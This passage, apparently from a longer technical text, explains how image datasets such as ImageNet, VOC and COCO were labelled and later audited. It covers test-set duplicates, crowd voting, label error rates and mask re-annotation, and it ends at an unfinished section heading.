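The ResNet-110 network misclassified 2.9% of those 891 duplicates and 26.05% of the whole test set, so its error on the other 9,109 pictures was (26.05 − 0.0891 × 2.9) / 0.9109, or about 28.3%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, they measured an error of 29.2%. The published error rate was therefore about three percentage points too low.

Barz and Denzler tested six network designs, and the ranking hardly changed. It stayed the same on CIFAR-100, while on CIFAR-10, a version with ten categories, two designs that had been almost level swapped places. But all six were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might handle new pictures just as well but have scored lower than these six on the old test set, so its inventors might never have published it.

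The number of duplicates also depends on what counts as a duplicate. Barz and Denzler found 286 CIFAR-10 test pictures with a match in the training set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts any two pictures of the same object in the same pose as duplicates and finds about 800. Most models got 99 to 100% of these right, but leaving them out lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, because the models did well on the rest too.

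Test pictures can also leak into training through pretraining. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) identifies 229 CIFAR-100 test pictures that also appear in ImageNet's training set. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the best ImageNet model got 95.6% of them right, compared with 87.7% of the full test set and 87.5% of the test set without them. Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained model therefore needs to compare the test pictures with both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, which is much harder when the pretraining data is a crawl of the web.

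## Labelling what each picture shows and finding wrong labels

When a dataset's builders collect pictures by searching for a word, that word is only a guess at what each picture shows, and people have to check it. VOC's organisers trained a small team to label every object in each picture that was on their list of classes. ImageNet's builders had far too many candidate pictures for that, so they paid crowd workers to check only whether each picture contained the thing named in the search. Many of the errors that researchers later found in ImageNet's labels arose because workers were asked about only that one thing.

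### VOC's annotation event

For the 2007 edition, the ten or so VOC annotators met at the University of Leeds for what the organisers called an annotation party. The organisers took them through their written guidelines in detail, including awkward cases such as mirrors, transparent objects, and mud or snow on an object. During the event, the organisers periodically checked whether the annotators were following the guidelines, and the annotators could discuss unusual cases to settle them.

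One of the organisers then checked every label and looked for objects that the annotators had missed. Some objects were so small, dark or hidden that people could recognise them only by looking at the rest of the picture. The organiser marked these "difficult", and the scoring program ignores them, so finding or missing one doesn't affect a detector's score.

When the Pascal VOC organisers wrote up the 2007 edition, they knew of only one error in it: an annotator had recorded a viewpoint as "unspecified" when it should have been "frontal". That counts only errors that someone noticed and reported, so the true number is probably higher.

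This quality required a lot of work. The 2008 edition took around 700 person-hours, and the organisers needed new test pictures every year. New annotators tended to repeat the same mistakes until they knew the guidelines well, and at first nobody noticed until the annotation event was over. Everingham and colleagues describe how the organisers began sending each picture straight to a second annotator for checking, and posting common errors, without names, on a noticeboard. Checking took up a growing share of the annotators' time, reaching about half by the end.

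After 2008 the annotators worked in their own laboratories, but during the same three to five days so that they could discuss problems over Skype. The organisers had hoped to hand most of the work to crowd workers, but the boxes those workers drew weren't good enough, so the organisers used them only to sort the pictures beforehand.

### Crowd votes for ImageNet

ImageNet's workers saw a synset's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and selected the pictures that contained the object. The builders wanted variety, so they told workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

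Workers make mistakes and disagree with each other. In an example from Deng and colleagues, six workers judged whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one picture, four said yes to another, and three said yes to the last. The builders therefore collected several votes per picture and kept a picture only if a convincing majority said yes.

The builders varied the number of votes per picture, because a fixed number would have wasted money on easy synsets or let errors through on hard ones. For each synset, they first had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a random sample. They used these votes to work out how likely a picture was to belong to the synset after any given combination of yes and no votes. For every other picture in the synset, they collected votes until that likelihood passed a threshold.

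| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold is 0.95, a picture of a cat passes after two yes votes, with a confidence of 0.97. A picture of a Burmese cat reaches only 0.83 after two and 0.90 after three. Expressed as odds, its confidence is about 2.2 to 1 after one yes vote (0.69), 4.9 to 1 after two and 9 to 1 after three, so each further yes roughly doubles the odds. At that rate, a fourth would bring them to about 18 to 1, a confidence of just under 0.95, and a fifth to about 36 to 1, or 0.97. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' remark that "Burmese cat" might need five workers and "cat" far fewer.

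For both "cat" and "Burmese cat", a no vote roughly cancels a yes vote, since two yes votes and one no give about the same confidence as a single yes. A single no is strong evidence against "cat" but weaker evidence against "Burmese cat", presumably because a worker who votes no on a picture of a Burmese cat may just not know the breed.

Voting reduces mistakes that workers make independently. If each of five workers has an 80% chance of being right about a picture, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if 70% of all workers wrongly believe that a certain kind of ferret belongs to a category, a majority of five will accept such a picture 84% of the time. That is worse than asking one worker, and adding more votes would make it worse still. The confidence table can't reveal the problem if its figures also come from workers' votes, because those votes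 contain the same mistake.

### Listing every category in a picture

Detection labels have to cover every object in a picture that belongs to a listed category, so confirming one proposed category is not enough. ILSVRC's detection task had 200 categories and about 60,000 validation and test pictures, so asking about each category in each picture would have taken about 12 million questions. Russakovsky and colleagues compare this with the classification task, where 150,000 validation and test pictures needed one category each. Labelling the detection pictures this way would have taken 80 times as much work, not counting the work of drawing boxes.

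Asking general questions first reduced the work. If a worker says a picture contains no animals, no one needs to ask about cats, dogs, rabbits or any other animal on the list. If there is an animal, the next questions are about kinds of animal, such as mammals, and the questions become narrower until they reach individual categories among the 200. This saves many questions because most pictures contain only a few kinds of object. As a simplified example, suppose the 200 categories fell into 20 groups of ten, and a picture contained objects from two groups. It would need 20 questions about groups and 20 about categories, for a total of 40 instead of 200. For 60,000 such pictures, the number of questions would fall from 12 million to 2.4 million.

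A wrong yes to "Is there an animal?" leads to a few unnecessary questions, but a wrong no leaves every animal in the picture unlabelled, because workers get no further questions about animals. If a worker wrongly says no 2% of the time at each of three levels, about 6% of the objects go unlabelled. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore preferred broad questions with clear answers. "Is there a mammal?" is better than "Is there an animal that can climb trees?", which would eliminate more categories but leave workers unsure what to answer. They wrote the hierarchy of questions by hand and found it surprisingly time-consuming.

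Lin and colleagues also asked about groups first when they built COCO. They sorted their 91 categories into 11 groups, such as animals and furniture, and showed each worker the groups one at a time. A worker who saw something from a group dragged an icon for each category present onto one example of it, such as a dog icon onto one of the dogs. Eight workers did this for each of the 328,000 pictures, which took about 20,000 hours in total, or about 27 seconds per worker per picture.

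COCO counted a category as present if any of the eight workers marked it, whereas ImageNet required a majority. Later COCO workers would find and outline the individual objects in each reported category and could reject false reports, but they would never look for a category that all eight had missed. If each worker independently has at least a 50% chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.004.

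That calculation applies to objects that are reasonably easy to notice. If only one worker in five would spot a fork at the edge of a table, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The rule also lets in many false reports. If each worker wrongly marks "fork" in 2% of the pictures without one, about 15% of those pictures will get at least one false mark, which somebody has to remove later.

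Lin and colleagues tested the rule against seven experts, all co-authors of the COCO paper, and took the experts' majority vote as the truth. Eight crowd workers together found more of the categories than any single expert did. The comparison somewhat favours the crowd, since it sets eight people against one, but the builders faced that same choice in practice. Using more than eight workers would have helped little, as the share of categories found levelled off at nine or ten workers. The experts also often disagreed with one another, either because a picture was unclear or because they understood a category differently.

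### Audits of ImageNet's labels

The organisers of ILSVRC have never published the test labels for the current list of 1,000 categories, so most researchers report scores on the 50,000 validation pictures, and the audits have concentrated on those too. Checking each picture against 1,000 categories by hand is a huge job, so every audit has used trained models to reduce the work.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a ResNet-50 network to find pictures that might be mislabelled. For each picture, the network gave every category a probability. If the recorded label was "tiger" but the network gave tiger 5% and cheetah 90%, the label was probably wrong. The method used such conflicts to estimate the total number of wrong labels, then flagged that many pictures, starting with those where another category's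 probability exceeded the recorded one's by the most.

Northcutt and colleagues used a model to flag 5,440 pictures in ImageNet's validation set whose labels might be wrong. Five crowd workers then compared each picture with examples of the recorded label and of the model's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the recorded label alone. By this rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.83% of the validation set. The same method found errors in 5.85% of CIFAR-100's test pictures and 1.54% of Caltech 256.

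Of the 2,916 errors, 1,428 were cases where most workers preferred the model's suggestion, and 293 were cases where most said that neither label fitted. Most workers therefore judged the recorded label wrong in 1,721 cases, or 3.4% of the set. In another 598, no answer got a majority. In the remaining 597, most workers said that both objects were in the picture, so the recorded label was true but incomplete. Nobody checked the 44,560 pictures that the model hadn't flagged, and a model trained on ImageNet's labels is likely to have learned some of their errors and so missed them. The figure of 5.83% is therefore the minimum share of labels that this rule would count as errors.

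Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, focused on pictures with several right answers. They took ten validation pictures from each category, 10,000 in all. For each picture, they combined the top five predictions from each of ten models with the recorded label, which gave about 14 candidate labels. For every candidate, workers answered ImageNet's original question of whether the picture contained the object. This usually left fewer than five plausible labels. A new group of workers then saw the plausible labels side by side, chose one for each object in the picture, and said which object was the main one.

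Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that differed from the recorded label. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a German spiked helmet, workers often chose the military uniform as the main object, but models trained on ImageNet still tended to answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a quirk of ImageNet, where pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms but those labelled "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet. Relying on this quirk raises a model's ImageNet score without making it better at identifying the main object in a photograph.

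Pictures with several objects also make models look worse than they are. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was over 10% lower on these pictures than on pictures with one object. When they accepted the label of any object in the picture, the gap almost disappeared. (ILSVRC's organisers had foreseen the difficulty, and allowed five guesses per picture because of it.)

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, set out to correct the labels of the whole validation set. According to Kisel and colleagues, who compared the audits, Beyer's team kept the recorded label when six models all predicted it, as they did for about half of the pictures. Five people reviewed each of the other pictures. About 15% of pictures received several labels, and about 6% received none because they were too ambiguous.

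Measured against the new labels, recent models had improved on older ones by much less than their published scores suggested. Beyer and colleagues also found that some models' predictions now matched the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. The method can still miss objects, because if all six models predicted "desk" for a picture that also contained a printer, nobody looked for the printer.

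Kisel and colleagues also describe a 2020 audit in which Vaishaal Shankar and others relabelled 40% of the validation set, with an emphasis on pictures that deserve several labels. The audit put the share of such pictures at 18.3%.

The audits often disagree. Kisel and colleagues combined the published corrections and found that more than one audit had checked 57.2% of the validation pictures. The audits gave identical labels to only 33% of the validation set, a little over half of the pictures they had in common. They used different rules for ambiguous pictures and different interpretations of the categories. Where they agreed, they confirmed the original label nearly 94% of the time, but those are probably the easier pictures.

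### Categories that people cannot tell apart

Some of these disagreements arise because the category definitions overlap, so a closer look at the picture can't settle them. ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook computer". WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook computer as a small compact portable computer. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training pictures, it assigned 36% of the laptops to "laptop" and 45% to "notebook".

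The labels for "tiger cat" are worse. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, and a "tabby", another of the 1,000 categories, as a grey or tawny cat mottled with black. Many striped cats fit both definitions. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for several small wild cats of Central and South America, and the search returned pictures of those, along with many tigers, which have their own category. OpenCLIP classified 57% of the "tiger cat" training pictures as tabbies, 24% as tigers and 7% as tiger cats. Some of these classifications could be wrong, but the model recognised 99% of the pictures in the "tiger" category, so Kisel and colleagues think that about a quarter of the "tiger cat" pictures show tigers.

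In at least one case, the pictures changed what the category meant. The synset "sunglass" is defined as a lens that concentrates sunlight to start a fire, but the search returned sunglasses and the workers accepted them, so the category now duplicates "sunglasses".

Kisel and colleagues sorted through the categories that a strong model often got wrong and identified 151 that overlap with others. These include near-synonyms, parts and wholes (such as "space bar" and "computer keyboard"), and broad and narrow terms (such as "tusker" and "Indian elephant"). The organisers of ILSVRC had ensured that no category was an ancestor of another in WordNet, but WordNet doesn't record all such relations. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73% on the 151 categories and 87% on the rest.

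Other categories have clear definitions that ordinary workers can't apply. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation pictures of four members of the weasel family, 50 for each.

| Category | Labels the expert confirmed |
|---|---|
| Mink | 34 of 50 |
| Weasel | 22 of 50 |
| Polecat | 16 of 50 |
| Black-footed ferret | 1 of 50 |

The black-footed ferret is a wild North American species, but 40 of its 50 pictures show domestic ferrets, which have no category in the list of 1,000. The synset's names include plain "ferret", so the search returned pets. A worker who saw a ferret under that name had little reason to reject it, so more votes would not have corrected these labels. Kisel and colleagues conclude that for labels of this kind one expert is more useful than any number of crowd workers. Not all of the other labels the expert rejected are wrong, since the expert found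 30% of the mink pictures too unclear to identify.

### The relabelling of 2026

The most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited and trained seven people, who relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and drew a box around each object they named. They worked much more like VOC's annotators than like ImageNet's crowd. They discussed problems in a group chat, and a lead annotator stayed with the project throughout.

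Each annotator worked on one group of related categories at a time, and looked through the pictures in the group before labelling any. A detector proposed five boxes per picture, and OpenCLIP listed its 20 best guesses with example pictures. The annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. For animals and plants they consulted iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have identified. They traced one photograph of a snake to a wildlife biologist in Utah. ImageNet labelled it a Saharan horned viper, but it was an American sidewinder, which looks almost the same.

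The researchers had expected to write the guidelines once, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators then zoomed in and labelled things a few dozen pixels wide, such as the socks of a person beside a fountain, and the labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked. So the researchers changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out when a person first sees the picture.

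The new labels divide the validation set as follows.

| What the new labels show | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One category, same as the old label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several categories, including the old label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One category, different from the old label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several categories, none of them the old label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Nothing from the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

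The last three rows add up to 6,036 pictures, so about 12% of the old labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of all pictures have several valid labels, compared with 15% for Beyer and colleagues and 22% for Tsipras and colleagues. All three groups labelled the same pictures, so the difference must come from their procedures. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is higher because they started by labelling everything. The share of pictures with several labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for which objects count.

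The new labels also have weaknesses. None of the annotators was a wildlife expert, all had a European background, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. Annotators are now going through the pictures again, using the final guidelines and suggestions from multimodal language models.

They chose these models because of a test in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, which used difficult pictures that GPT-4o and trained annotators had labelled differently. When the annotators saw the model's answer, they accepted it or added it to their own in about half of the cases. In the rest, they judged that the model was wrong and their own label was right. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either does alone. That seems right for these pictures, although the annotators were judging their own labels and could have missed errors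 they shared with the model.

### How 99.7% precision fits with a 12% error rate

Deng and colleagues, who built ImageNet, reported a precision of 99.7%, the share of pictures in a category that show the thing it names. They took a random sample of 80 synsets from different levels of the WordNet tree and had a separate group of people verify every picture. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of ILSVRC's test pictures by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% were labelled correctly.

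The people who checked labels for Russakovsky and colleagues must have accepted many that the annotators of 2026 rejected, because chance in sampling can't explain the gap between that check and the audits. The organisers divided the validation and test pictures at random, so both sets should have about the same share of errors. If 12% of the labels were wrong by the checkers' standard, 1,500 pictures would contain about 180 errors.

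The main reason, as Tsipras and colleagues point out, is that ImageNet's workers saw one proposed label and said whether it applied, without choosing a label themselves or knowing what the other categories were. One validation picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least eleven other categories, including a desk, a printer and a keyboard. A worker would have said yes to any of these. The picture's label depended on which search had found it, and any of these labels would have counted as correct when someone measured precision. This accounts for the 15,279 pictures whose old label is true but incomplete. Neither count includes them as errors, but a model that answers "desk" for the picture of the mouse still loses a point.

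Many labels are wrong because workers were asked only whether a picture matched a given label. A worker who sees a sidewinder under the heading "Saharan horned viper" has no reason to think of sidewinders, and one who sees a domestic ferret under "ferret" will accept it. Tsipras and colleagues found that workers who judged labels one at a time often accepted several incompatible labels for the same object, such as different breeds of terrier, of which ImageNet has 24. A checker who asks the same question and knows no more about terriers will accept those labels again. A precision of 99.7% from such a check measures how often the checkers agreed with the workers.

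Part of the 12% comes from a change in the labelling rules. Volkov and colleagues revised some category definitions and left out objects that are hard to notice. If a worker in 2010 correctly confirmed a small object in the background, the new labels may omit it, and the old label then counts as wrong even though the object is there.

Dataset builders can avoid many wrong labels by showing annotators the likely alternatives together, as Tsipras and colleagues did. For a category like "polecat", they also need an annotator who can recognise the animal.

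### What wrong labels do to scores

Correcting the labels raises some models' scores much more than others'. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 pictures that have at least one valid label, and accepted any valid label as correct. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91.3%.

Accepting more answers ought to raise every score, so EVA-02 must have lost about as much as it gained, probably because it had learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's wrong labels, which no longer counted as correct. When a picture had one valid label and its old label was wrong, EVA-02 gave the valid label 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 gave it 46%, even though EVA-02 was far more accurate overall. Some of GPT-5.4's gain could also come from the models' suggestions, if these drew the annotators towards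 answers that models tend to give.

Northcutt and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in older networks. On mislabelled pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the right labels less often. Correcting ImageNet's labels didn't change the ranking of the models they tested. But they estimated that if the share of mislabelled pictures increased by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

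Newer test sets that use ImageNet's categories with different pictures also contain wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many without relabelling any pictures. They took the pictures on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the label. On ImageNet with the new labels, it differed for 4.74% of these pictures, which they took as the rate at which both models are wrong together. On ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 newer pictures, the models agreed on 6,801, and their answer differed from the label for 11.15% of those. They attributed the difference between the two rates to wrong labels, which gives (0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801, or about 436 pictures.

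They call this a lower bound, but it assumes that the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets. That is plausible for ImageNetV2, whose builders copied ImageNet's way of collecting pictures, but less so for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 drawings, where the same calculation gives 2,861 wrong labels. Two models could easily misread the same drawing, and the method would then count a correct label as an error.

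## Drawing boxes and outlines around objects

ImageNet's builders could settle yes-or-no labels by vote because many workers give exactly the same answer. Two people who draw a box around the same dog almost never draw the same box, so a vote would need a rule for how close two boxes must be to count as a match, and every voter would have to draw a box. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that drawing a box is much harder and slower than answering a multiple-choice question, so they had one worker draw each box and others check it.

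If drawing a box took 30 seconds and checking it took 5, three independent drawings would take 90 seconds, while one drawing and two checks would take 40. Even if a quarter of the boxes failed the first check and had to be redrawn, the average would be only about 52 seconds.

### Three small tasks for ImageNet's boxes

ILSVRC's organisers split the work into three tasks, each done by a different worker. The first worker draws a box around one instance of a category known to be in the picture. The second checks that box. The third checks whether any instance still has no box, and if so, the picture goes back for another one to be drawn. Each drawing task therefore involves only one box, even if the picture shows a flock of sheep. To catch careless checkers, the organisers mixed in pictures for which they already knew the right answer.

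The second task guards against loose boxes, which give a detector the wrong position to learn. The third guards against missing boxes, which are worse because the detector then learns to treat the unboxed dog as background.

Workers boxed only the visible parts of an object. Russakovsky and colleagues rejected boxing the whole object because annotators would disagree about where the hidden parts are, such as the feet of someone whose legs are behind a table.

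The organisers tested the system on 200 pictures from each of ten categories, including balloons, bears, bottles and people. In 97.9% of the pictures every instance had a box, and 99.2% of the boxes were tight. The objects without boxes were very small, blurred or in deep shadow. No box had an intersection over union (IoU) below 50% with the correct box. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

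These are very good results, but the pictures were fairly easy to box. ILSVRC pictures contain an average of only 1.6 instances of their category, and workers didn't have to box anything else. By 2012 they had drawn about 593,000 boxes in 524,000 training pictures and had also boxed all 150,000 validation and test pictures.

### VOC's flags and unlabelled borders

Unlike VOC's crowd workers, ILSVRC's drew usable boxes, probably because ILSVRC gave them less to do at a time and checked every box. VOC required a box and several flags for every object from twenty classes, which gave workers paid by the picture a reason to hurry through crowded ones. ILSVRC's organisers left out the flags so that they could get more objects boxed.

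VOC's flags included "difficult", which excludes an object from scoring, and "truncated", which marks an object whose box doesn't cover its full extent, such as a car that runs past the edge of the photograph or a person visible only from the waist up. Researchers can use the "truncated" flag to leave such objects out of the training data or to check whether a detector does worse on them. Everingham and colleagues consider it essential to write guidelines for such labelling decisions before annotation starts.

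Outlines need even more decisions than boxes, since the annotator has to follow every edge. Everingham and colleagues found that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as boxing it. They gradually increased the share of annotation time spent on outlining and checking outlines to about half, and sent each annotator a report on their errors. Even so, only about 7,000 of VOC's 27,000 boxed objects were eventually outlined.

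VOC's masks leave an unlabelled border about 5 pixels wide along each outline. The scoring program ignores those pixels, so annotators don't have to decide which side of the edge a blurred pixel belongs to. The border covers a larger share of small objects. If half of the border lies inside the outline of a square object 40 pixels wide, the scored part is 35 pixels wide, and 23% of the object's area goes unscored. Thin parts, such as the spokes of a bicycle, can fall entirely within the border.

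### How COCO's workers outlined objects

COCO's builders wanted a mask for every instance, and they used crowd workers for all of it. The workers who listed the categories in each picture had marked only one example of each category. In the next stage, called instance spotting, a worker placed a cross on every instance of one category, up to ten. The page showed the example from the previous stage, which helped workers find the first instance quickly, and a magnifying glass helped them find small ones. Eight workers did this for each picture.

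A single worker then outlined each object by clicking points around its edge to form a polygon. The crosses placed by eight people often fell on the same few objects, so Lin and colleagues released the outlining tasks one after another and skipped any cross that an existing mask already covered. The worker could also reject a false report from the first stage.

Most workers drew rough outlines at first. Lin and colleagues therefore required workers to pass a test for each category by outlining an object closely enough to match a known answer. About one worker in three passed.

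Other workers then checked finished masks in grids of 64 and picked out the poor ones. Four masks in each grid were known to be bad, and a worker had to find at least three of them to complete the task. Three workers checked each mask. If any of them judged it poor, two more checked it, and the mask was kept only if four of the five approved. If a mask was discarded, the object went back to be outlined again.

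This rule removes most bad masks but lets through many mediocre ones. Suppose each checker has a 5% chance of rejecting a good mask, a 20% chance of rejecting a slightly loose one and a 70% chance of rejecting a bad one. Then 98% of good masks pass, along with 76% of loose ones and 4% of bad ones.

Some pictures, such as those of a packed stadium or a truckload of bananas, contain too many objects to outline individually. After outlining 10 to 15 objects of one category in a picture, workers painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region. The scoring program ignores these regions, so finding objects there doesn't affect a detector's score.

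### What COCO's masks cost

Lin and colleagues give the time taken for two of the three main stages, but for outlining they give only a rate of "over 22 worker hours per 1,000 segmentations".

| Stage | Workers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the categories | 8 per picture | About 20,000 |
| Spotting the instances | 8 per picture | About 10,000 |
| Outlining 2.5 million instances | 1 per instance | About 55,000 |
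| Sum | | About 85,000 |

The rate works out at 79 seconds per mask. With three workers per object instead of one, outlining alone would have taken 165,000 hours.

The sum is well above the "over 70,000 worker hours" that Lin and colleagues report. They don't explain the difference, but there are two likely reasons. Their total may predate changes they made after the first version of their paper, when they raised the number of workers in the first two stages to eight and added mask checking. The figure of 2.5 million may also include objects that nobody outlined. With the later count of 1.5 million instances, outlining would have taken 33,000 hours and all three stages 63,000, which leaves some of the reported total for checking.

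### What people found when they redrew COCO

Several groups have since gone back over COCO's masks. In 2024, Singh, Yadav and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, looked through thousands of them and described five recurring faults:

- The outlines are coarse, because straight lines between clicks cut across curves.
- Masks have no holes. The drawing tool couldn't erase the inside of a polygon, so the handles of scissors are filled in.
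- Some masks of partly hidden objects include the thing in front and others go around it.
- Some objects have no mask, and some masks cover several objects, such as a bunch of bananas.
- In 410 places in the validation set, two masks cover nearly the same area, often one object with two labels, such as an armchair marked as both chair and couch.

*Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), which introduced another re-annotation called Sama-COCO, also reports noisy boundaries and problems with objects that are partly behind others.

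Outlines remain inexact even after annotators redraw them. For *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation*, Zimmermann, Szeto and Ratle (2023) had several annotators outline the same 24 COCO objects and told them to aim for no error. The outlines were on average 0.52 pixels from a consensus outline, and 0.41 pixels after a specialist reviewed them and the annotators tried again. Review helped most where annotators had understood the instructions differently, and helped little at sharp curves or where an object was nearly the same colour as its background.

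A half-pixel difference between two outlines matters more for a small object than for a large one. If one outline of a square 100 pixels wide lies half a pixel inside another on every side, their IoU is 98%. For a square 20 pixels wide it is 90%, so two careful people could miss a 95% threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose objects with no holes and little in front of them, so people would probably agree less on the outlines of ordinary COCO objects.

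### Whether better masks change the ranking

Singh and colleagues corrected COCO's masks and called the result COCO-ReM. They redrew each mask from the old one using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a Meta model that outlines whatever object a user points to. They then inspected every mask in the validation set and fixed about 900 that SAM had got wrong. They also added about 6,100 masks from LVIS, a later relabelling of COCO's pictures, and about 1,100 that detectors had found. Because some of these replaced old masks, the validation set grew by less than that, from 36,781 objects to 40,689. The median IoU between the corrected masks and COCO's originals was 84%.

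They tested fifty published detectors on both sets of masks, using average precision (AP), a score out of 100 for how well a model's detections match the labels. All fifty scored higher on the new masks, although they had trained on the old ones. The best gained 7.7 points. Four strong models that they examined more closely gained almost nothing when a match needed an IoU of only 50%, but about 16 points when it needed 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from sharper edges. Adding the missing objects lowered scores slightly.

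The ranking of models also changed. Models that build each mask from the whole picture, such as Mask2Former, often overtook those that first find a box and then fill in a mask inside it, such as ViTDet. Singh and colleagues judged Mask2Former's outlines visibly sharper, and concluded that it had been penalised for this when scored against the old masks.

Their conclusion is plausible, but SAM had drawn most of the new masks, and it produces masks in a way more like Mask2Former's than ViTDet's. That similarity could explain some of the change in ranking. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence from human ratings in *Segment Anything*. They gave SAM the boxes that ViTDet had found in COCO's pictures. SAM's masks scored 46.5 AP against ViTDet's 51.0, but people who rated masks from both models on LVIS preferred SAM's. Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet had learned the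 habits of COCO's annotators, which SAM could not have done.

Singh and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in eleven categories where scores fell on the new masks. Detectors trained on COCO often filled in the handles of scissors and included the plates in their masks of dining tables, mistakes that raised their scores when they were tested against the old masks.

*COCONut*, a second correction from 2024 by Deng, Yu and colleagues, used different tools to relabel COCO's training and validation pictures, and added pictures from elsewhere. (This is Xueqing Deng of ByteDance, not ImageNet's Jia Deng.) The team trained the same model twice on the same 118,000 pictures, once with the old labels and once with the new, and measured its mask AP against both sets of labels.

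| Training labels | AP on COCO's validation labels | AP on the new validation labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| COCONut | 37.5 | 44.4 |

Each version gets the top score on labels made in its own style, so a higher score partly measures how well a model has learned the annotators' habits. The COCO-trained model gained only one point from the new labels, far less than the detectors gained on COCO-ReM. The models differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but the size of the gain evidently depends on who redraws the masks and how.

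### A model draws and people correct

Mintun and colleagues built SA-1B, the dataset behind SAM, by using each version of the model to help label the data for the next. They began with a version trained on public datasets. An annotator clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask, and the annotator corrected it with more clicks or a brush and eraser. As they retrained SAM on the results, the time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. This stage produced 4.3 million masks in 120,000 pictures.

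The second stage was meant to capture objects that annotators had tended to skip. SAM filled in the masks it predicted with high confidence and people outlined the remaining objects, which brought the time per mask back up to 34 seconds. This stage added 5.9 million masks. At that speed, the work took about 56,000 hours, roughly as long as outlining all of COCO's 2.5 million objects would have taken.

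In the third stage, a program generated all the masks by prompting SAM with a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million pictures. It kept the stable masks with high confidence scores and removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks without category names. Drawing them by hand at COCO's rate would have taken 24 million hours.

Mintun and colleagues measured the quality of these masks by having professional annotators correct all of them in 500 pictures, about 50,000 masks. The original and corrected masks had an IoU above 90% in 94% of cases. They compare this with an IoU of 85 to 91% between different human annotators in earlier studies. The comparison is biased in SAM's favour, because the annotators edited its masks with its help, whereas two people who draw separately start from nothing. The test also doesn't count objects that SAM missed.

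Deng and colleagues kept people involved throughout the labelling of COCONut. A detector proposed boxes, raters corrected them, and another model turned the boxes into masks. This took 10 seconds per object, compared with 10 minutes for an expert using Photoshop. Photoshop is a very slow baseline, since COCO's workers had needed only about 79 seconds. The masks were high quality, and those from raters matched those from experts with an IoU above 95% for 96.3% of a sample of objects. As the team retrained the models on corrected labels, the average share of proposals that raters rejected fell from 78% to 43%.

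For *SAM 3*, Meta's researchers also automated much of the checking. One model suggests phrases for a picture, such as "striped cat", and SAM 3 outlines whatever matches. Two checks, much like ILSVRC's, then establish whether each mask is good and whether any matching object has been left out. People did both checks for the first 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. The researchers then trained a language model on those decisions and used it for most of the checking, while people corrected the pairs that failed.

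The team timed four ways of annotating pictures of food and drink. The average times cover a mix of phrases, 88.5% of which name something that isn't in the picture.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person starts from the phrase | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| Person starts from the model's masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| Separate checks and corrections, all by people | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
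| Models check, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Starting from an existing mask saved surprisingly little time. Most of the saving came from quickly dismissing phrases for objects that weren't in the picture, so a dataset with fewer such phrases would save much less time. The main human-corrected dataset has 52 million masks in 5.2 million pictures. A second dataset, made without human involvement, has 1.4 billion masks in 39 million pictures.

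### How labels inherit a model's errors

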